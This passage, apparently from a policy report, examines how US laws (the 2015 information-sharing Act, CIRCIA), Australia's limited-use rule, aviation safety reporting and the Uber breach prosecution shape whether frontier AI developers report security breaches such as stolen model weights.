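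If the Act expires, it will continue to cover information that companies shared beforehand, such as indicators that a developer sent to CISA on December 10. A developer that finds an intruder on December 14 would have to report without that protection or hope that Congress again makes a renewal retroactive, so a cautious lawyer might well tell the company to wait.

### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022. It will require certain companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. Neither duty applies until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The rule was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident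 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

The law applies to companies in critical infrastructure sectors such as energy, finance and information technology, and leaves CISA to define which of them are covered. The agency's April 2024 proposal would cover more than 300,000 organizations, including most companies in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses and companies of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. AI is not its own sector, but the proposal would probably cover OpenAI and Anthropic because they are large technology companies with government customers.

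CIRCIA's proposed rule would probably also cover a theft of weights. It defines a reportable incident partly as one that causes a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in a company's systems. Unlike the state laws on frontier AI, it doesn't require that anyone be hurt. If the final rule keeps this wording, CIRCIA would become the main US law requiring a frontier developer to report stolen weights. The proposal concerns incidents in the reporting company's own systems, so a developer might not have to report an attack by its agents on somebody else.

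The final rule may be narrower than the proposal. Mascellino reports that many comments asked for a smaller scope and a closer match with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A second law-firm note from Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, describes the White House review as a last chance for companies to ask for changes.

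CIRCIA protects a report better than the 2015 Act does. An opponent in a lawsuit cannot obtain the report, or drafts and messages that the company wrote solely to prepare it, through discovery or use them in evidence. In the earlier example of a breach detected on March 1, customers could usually obtain the developer's March 3 email to the FBI, but not a CIRCIA report sent to CISA the same day. They could still obtain the access logs and the engineers' chat messages, because the company did not create those solely for the report.

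CISA must pass CIRCIA reports to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so the FBI could receive them without a separate email from the company. Regulators may not use information obtained solely from a CIRCIA report in an enforcement case, unless they have agreed to accept such reports in place of the ones they require.

A company that does not report loses some of this protection. CISA can ask the company for information and issue a subpoena if it does not respond adequately within 72 hours. If the answers to the subpoena suggest a crime or a regulatory violation, CISA may give them to the Justice Department or a federal regulator to use against the company. CIRCIA sets no fine for late reporting, so M would rise mainly because the company would lose this protection and could be held in contempt of court if it defied the subpoena.

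Until the rule takes effect, a company that voluntarily submits a report can ask CISA to protect it under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which dates from 2002. The program exempts protected information from public-records laws and bars agencies and private litigants from using it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. But the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure, and a developer might struggle to show that a research network qualifies.

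### What the two laws leave exposed

| Risk to the company | 2015 Act | CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues it for reporting | Protected if it uses CISA's channels | Protected |
| Someone sues it over the breach | Not protected | Not protected |
| An opponent demands its copy of the report | No specific protection | Protected |
| An opponent demands its access logs | Not protected | Not protected |
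| Reporting waives privilege | Protected | Protected |
| A journalist files a public-records request | Protected | Protected |
| A regulator relies on the report | Mostly protected | Mostly protected |
| Customers leave after a leak | Not protected | Not protected |
| A cloud supplier says the report broke its contract | Not protected | Protected for a required report |

The last row needs a qualification. The 2015 Act expressly preserves private contracts. CIRCIA, however, bars lawsuits based solely on a report to CISA, so a supplier should not be able to sue over such a report. The supplier could still decline to renew the contract.

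Most of L is in the unprotected rows. Suppose the $500 million loss in the first example consists of $250 million from lost customers, $200 million from lawsuits over the breach and $50 million from regulators. A rule that kept regulators from using the report would remove at most $50 million, well short of the $160 million needed to make reporting cheaper. The laws would therefore have to work mainly by keeping reports secret, but neither law can stop an employee, a hacker or a required notice to customers from revealing the breach.

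### State AI laws and Australia's limited-use rule

California's SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not stop the attorney general from using them. If a developer reported that its model weights were unencrypted, he could cite that admission against the company. Under CIRCIA, he would need to learn of the missing encryption from another source.

Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. A state agency in Illinois can do little about a threat to national security, so a report that stays with that agency may protect the company without helping anyone else.

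Australia tries to keep helping a company through a cyber incident separate from punishing it. When a company voluntarily gives information about an incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, or to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, legislation passed in 2024 limits how that information can be used. They may share it for purposes such as responding to the incident, but nobody may use it to investigate most civil and regulatory violations by the company or to take enforcement action over them. Courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the company.

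The government stresses that this is not a safe harbour. Regulators can still use their own powers to demand the same facts from the company, and customers can still sue over the breach.

The Directorate had in mind a problem that its head, Rachel Noble, described to a parliamentary committee in 2021. The agency had learned from the news that a large company had been breached, and the company's lawyers were slow to let the agency help. Two weeks later the agency could still offer only generic advice, and three months later an intruder was back in the network. Limited use addresses the lawyers' fear that facts given to the agency will reach a regulator, but it does not give companies a reason to call if they see no benefit in the agency's help.

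### The aviation model

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation that the FAA discovers another way. Pilots,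 controllers and others now file roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Breach reporting could copy the neutral recipient and the waiver of penalties more easily than the anonymity, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of one theft could identify the company. A pooled quarterly count, such as "developers detected four thefts of research", would hide each company's identity better, but the FBI could not use it to find an intruder.

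Pilots also have different incentives from AI developers. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a license, which the FAA can promise not to take. Developers fear how customers and investors will react, and no agency can control that. The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure program for airlines and other companies is a closer comparison. A company can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. A regulator could offer similar terms to developers that report weak security.

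### Whether protection brings in more reports

Results under the 2015 Act have been discouraging. To carry out the Act, the Department of Homeland Security built an automated system for exchanging indicators. In June 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were sending indicators through it, though many more had signed up to receive them. In 2024, the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators exchanged had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

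The legal protections did not change in those two years, so they cannot explain the fall. They were evidently not enough to make companies share. That fits Gordon and colleagues' model, in which each firm prefers to receive information without giving any. The audits are weaker evidence about breach reports, because a company can send the address of a suspicious server without admitting that it was breached.

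The recent lapses were a crude test of whether companies stop sharing when protection disappears. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. The members of his alliance had already agreed to share with one another, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that repeated lapses undermine the certainty companies need. This would apply more to a developer's first report than to a long-standing exchange.

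Australia's figures are too recent to show much about whether its limited use protection encourages reporting. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to more than 1,200 incidents in the year to June 2025, 11% more than a year earlier. The protection began partway through that year, but a rise in attacks would also have increased the number.

Aviation has the best record, because pilots used the program much more once NASA received the reports. But the change involved a new recipient as well as stronger promises of confidentiality. Pilots also got protection from penalties for their own mistakes, and the 2015 Act offers companies nothing comparable.

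### The conviction of Uber's security chief

In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied its data and demanded money. They had taken information on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency under oath ten days earlier.

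Sullivan did not tell the FTC. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards researchers for finding security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later under a new chief executive. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with the states.

In October 2022, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. Orrick warned that others in Sullivan's position should expect to go to prison.

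The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025. Sullivan had argued that the agreements authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court rejected this argument because permission granted later does not make an earlier intrusion lawful.

Neither crime covers silence alone. Obstruction requires a pending government proceeding, and misprision requires an act of concealment. A developer that finds an intruder, repairs its systems and tells nobody has probably committed neither. It could be committing a crime, however, if it paid the intruder to sign a false statement or hid the breach from an agency already investigating its security.

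The case also shows a personal risk that the inequality leaves out because it treats the company as a single decision-maker. Uber's shareholders paid the $148 million, but Sullivan himself was convicted. A security chief who could go to prison may push the company to report a breach even when silence is cheaper for it. Fear of prison could also lead him to call a lawyer before he writes anything down, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

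### The White House accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

None of these steps requires a company to tell the government about a breach. The standards for internal controls could add that requirement, for example by making a company decide in advance who will call the FBI. An outside auditor might also discover a breach that managers had hidden, which would raise p. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face a penalty only if its conduct also violated a law, such as a ban on deceiving customers.

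### Protected volunteering or a legal duty

Business groups want Congress to keep reporting voluntary and make the protections permanent. In a letter to the leaders of the armed services committees, 35 of them argued that defenders need to share information quickly because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that their speed depends on legal certainty. A company that reports voluntarily can also send useful information on the first day, while a company with a legal duty to report may send only the minimum after its lawyers have checked every sentence.

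Supporters of mandates reply that the companies with the most to hide will not volunteer. Congress passed CIRCIA after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks showed how much the government depended on voluntary cooperation, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). A mandate would also reduce the extra scrutiny that Arnold and Llerena expect companies that report breaches to face, because rival companies would have to report too.

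*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compares ways to govern AI security, drawing on seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It rates government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the most burdensome for companies. Those standards would include incident reports, inspections, government attempts to breach companies' security, and protection for whistleblowers. Voluntary collaboration rates lowest for security and imposes almost no burden. These ratings are judgments based on other industries, since no comparable regime exists for frontier AI.

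The disagreement is largely about why companies stay silent. Better protection should be enough if they want to report but fear the legal consequences, but only a legal duty will get them to report if they see nothing to gain. The unused sharing system suggests that companies see nothing to gain from sharing routine threat data. Both explanations could be true for severe breaches, where the fear is greater, and CIRCIA is designed for that case because it combines a duty to report with legal protection.

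Some critics object that a company could use a shielded report to escape the consequences of its own negligence. Suppose a developer leaves its weights unencrypted, they are stolen, and it promptly reports the theft to CISA. Defenders can answer that the shield protects the report but not the negligence, so shareholders can still demand the logs and a regulator can still open its own investigation. This is a good answer when the breach is already public, but otherwise the regulator may never know to investigate, and some careless companies will escape punishment. The government accepts this in exchange for learning about thefts it would otherwise miss.

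Lawmakers could reduce the downside of these protections by limiting them to companies with sound security. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives a company sued over a data breach a defense to some claims if it had followed a recognized cybersecurity framework. The defense applies whether or not the company reported the breach, but a legislature could make prompt reporting a second condition.

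A cap on damages would be a larger reward. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. They argue that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt and document strict safety practices in return for federal certification. They also acknowledge the main weakness, that a cap limits what victims can recover without limiting the harm.

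A cap on damages might reduce the expected loss, L, enough to change some decisions about reporting a breach when most of that loss comes from lawsuits, as it might after a leak of users' conversations. After a theft of weights, most of the loss would probably come from investors who think rivals can now catch up, and a cap would not change that belief.
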